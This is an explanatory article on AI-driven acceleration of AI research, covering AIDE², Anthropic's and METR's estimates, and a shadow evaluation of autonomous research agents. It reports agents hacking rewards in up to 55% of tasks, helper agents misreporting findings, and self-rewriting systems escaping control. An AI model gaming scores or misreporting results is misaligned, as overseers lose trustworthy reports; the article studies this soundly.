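A weak test may let one bad patch through in a single repair, as with the February bills. The same test does more damage in a self-improvement loop, because the loop could keep an agent whose bad patches passed, and every later version would start from that agent's code.

AIDE² guards against this by grading agents on hidden data. This seems to have helped reduce reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. On a separate set of programming tasks, the original agent hacked the reward in 55% of cases, the improved agent in 32% and the engineers' agent in 39%. Nobody had selected the agents for honesty on those tasks. Still, 32% is a high rate for an agent that is meant to do research.

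Chen and colleagues rank checks by how trustworthy they are, from proof-checking programs at the top to a model's own opinion of its work at the bottom. They find that self-improvement has been strongest where the check is strongest, which fits AI's rapid progress in programming and mathematics. The finding also means that success in those fields is a poor guide to research where nobody can reliably score the results.

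Even a perfect check doesn't show whether the target was worth pursuing. For example, a loop can make a weather program more accurate when its owners should have been working on floods. In nearly all the systems in the survey, people still choose the check and review the results. Systems that rewrite their own standard of success without human review are rare. They would be the hardest to control, and presumably the hardest to evaluate, since their scores would rise whether or not they got better.

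### Anthropic's account

AI companies run much larger loops than AIDE², involving thousands of people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own programs, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

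Anthropic warns that counting lines of code measures quantity, not quality, and that eight is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several economic models to estimate the gain in a researcher's output. If the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, output more than doubles in all of the models. Other METR researchers disagree with Kwa's assumptions. In one standard formula, output is the square root of the product of code and all other work. If other work stays the same, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output. If Claude also needs twice as many lines to do the same thing, output only doubles.

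The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported comes from a March poll of 130 people, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for using another staff survey in a February risk report, because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

The account also includes measured results, not only people's estimates of their own speed. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. AI does best on problems like this one, which have a fixed goal and an automatic check.

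A more open-ended experiment tested whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Methods were judged by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own score and the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. If those scores were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would have closed half the gap. Two researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

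Anthropic also tested research judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview's suggestion was rated better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice was poor, so the test can't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general. Anthropic accepts this, and writes that large gaps remain in choosing goals and that nobody knows whether present training methods can close them.

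### METR's eleven weeks

All of those figures came from Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, METR's researchers spent eleven weeks checking whether the company's progress had sped up, and how much of the change was due to AI. Anthropic gave them scores for unreleased models, records of the computing used in training, and about 15 interviews with staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the findings at length, says METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration.

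METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure varied from 1.1 to 2.9 with different methods of analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's own estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

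| What people estimated | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| Staff's own productivity, in informal polls in October | up to 12 times |
| Progress on Anthropic's index | 1.9 times |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | about 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's gain. The gap between 12 and 2 needn't mean anyone was exaggerating. If half of a project is spent waiting for experiments to run, making the other half 12 times faster speeds up the whole project by only about 1.8 times, according to Amdahl's law.

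METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9 times its old speed, for example, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times without AI. The researchers had seen a lot of evidence, but they had to guess at the 80% because they couldn't compare Anthropic with a version of itself that didn't use AI, and they call the estimate very uncertain. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but they think other causes unrelated to AI mattered a good deal in late 2025.

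AI contributed mostly by assisting human researchers. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although staff described "signs of life". Claude can therefore write a very high share of merged code while people still make the most important decisions.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details of algorithmic progress and possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development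 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable motive for withholding the evidence, but outsiders have no way to test the 80% figure without it.

The index also relies on tasks that a computer can easily check. If AI is improving faster at those tasks than at the rest of research, 1.9 overstates the general acceleration. The comparison depends, too, on Anthropic's earlier rate of improvement. If the company's early progress was unusually slow, or its scores understated it, the later pace will look more dramatic than it was. If the true earlier rate was 20% higher, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. METR also lists reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

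METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR judged that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration.

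An intelligence explosion would require progress to keep accelerating, not just to double in pace. METR's estimate is a single measured change in speed with a wide interval, so it can't show whether the feedback model's condition for continued acceleration holds.

### Six days alone with a research question

METR studied what happens when researchers use AI, while Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know what AI agents can do without human researchers. They couldn't use an ordinary benchmark, because open-ended research has no automatic score, and they didn't trust conferences to judge the results. In two experiments, the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, and about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. A company can also have AI write dozens of papers cheaply, submit them all and mention only the one that is accepted.

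They therefore devised a test they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main question from a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. The people who had spent months on the question then graded the agent's work. They did this with two papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. This would be useful if, for example, a model had been trained on the maintenance records of old pumps and the landlord installed new ones.

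Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored the results 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") out of 6.

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 colleagues the team surveyed in advance expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix, but neither agent did. The team found no faked results. Helper agents misreported findings five times, and the main agent caught every case.

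The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but the agents didn't test them properly. The agent working on the personas question planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It got some encouraging results from the first, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tried six ways to detect unfamiliar data, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small or artificial tests, and decided to write a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

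That agent had more than 100 hours left but never went back to try a new approach. Both agents seemed to underestimate how much they could do in the time. Both finished with over half of the model budget unspent, even after the team had extended the deadline by a day.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers read the drafts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but listed them alongside trivial ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until the papers were honest but hard to read and not very interesting. They also forgot instructions, and both papers ran over NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review.

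AI reviewers could spot the faults, which suggests a way forward, because a reliable judge of research could serve as the check in a training loop. But Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers, both bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as perceptive.

To find out whether the scaffolding was the cause, they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. The model failed in much the same way, except that it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for its most promising idea.

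Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. The team required each agent to hand in a paper, which may have pushed one agent towards its negative result. Some of the team's leading members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They disclose this, and they published the graders' reviews and most of the agents' records. The models tested are a bigger limitation. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so the team couldn't test the company's strongest system, and newer models have come out since. Given how quickly models mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, a failure in the summer of 2026 is weak evidence about what models can do by the end of the year.

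### How both findings can be true

An agent that fails alone can still be very useful to somebody who supplies what it lacks. Suppose one of the original authors had checked on the agent after five hours, told it that it had too little data and asked it to return to the methods it had dropped. That would have taken the author a few minutes, and the agent would have done days of work. Researchers at Anthropic give this kind of direction all the time. METR measured how fast researchers and agents work together, whereas the shadow evaluations tested the agent alone.

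The two studies also scored different things. METR's index rises when models do better on tasks with clear answers. In the shadow evaluations, agents had to produce a contribution that experts would find new and convincing, and a model can't raise its score on that by trying thousands of variations against an automatic test. AI progress could double on the index without agents getting much better at choosing research questions.

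How much this gap will slow down AI depends on how much of AI research is open-ended. Anthropic shares Jack Clark's view that very little of it is. If they are right, agents could do nearly all the work that matters without writing a paper that NeurIPS would accept. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this is possible, and say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies resembles their two questions. Outsiders can't find out either, because most of the evidence is in the part of METR's report that Anthropic removed.

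If a substantial part of the work needs human judgement, AI can speed up research only so much until agents acquire that judgement. For example, if researchers spend a tenth of a project's time choosing directions and judging results, handing over the rest could make the project at most ten times faster. That limit is far above the present twofold speedup, so the shadow evaluations are no reason to expect progress to slow down soon. They are, however, evidence against the claim that AI can already do AI research without people.

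### What is the "self"?

The writer Eryk Salvaggio has questioned what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. In AIDE², one company's model rewrote the scaffolding around another company's model, but neither model changed. Weco's engineers chose the tasks, the budget and the rule for keeping a change. Anthropic uses staff, chips, data and earlier models to improve its series of models, and each new Claude is a separate product. Calling either process "AI improving itself" makes a company's work sound like something the machine does alone, and makes it easy to forget that people could decide to stop.

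The feedback in Good's argument requires only that better machines make it easier to build still better ones, whether the next machine is the same individual, a copy or a competitor's product. A machine tool that cuts parts for better machine tools likewise contributes to progress without improving itself. METR's finding is about a whole company that uses its models to build their successors, and it would be just as important whatever the process is called.

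The objection to calling this self-improvement is stronger when it comes to control. While people choose the goals, pay for the chips and judge the results, they are part of the system that is improving and are responsible for what it produces. An AI system that took over those jobs could much more accurately be called self-improving, and it would also be harder for people to stop.
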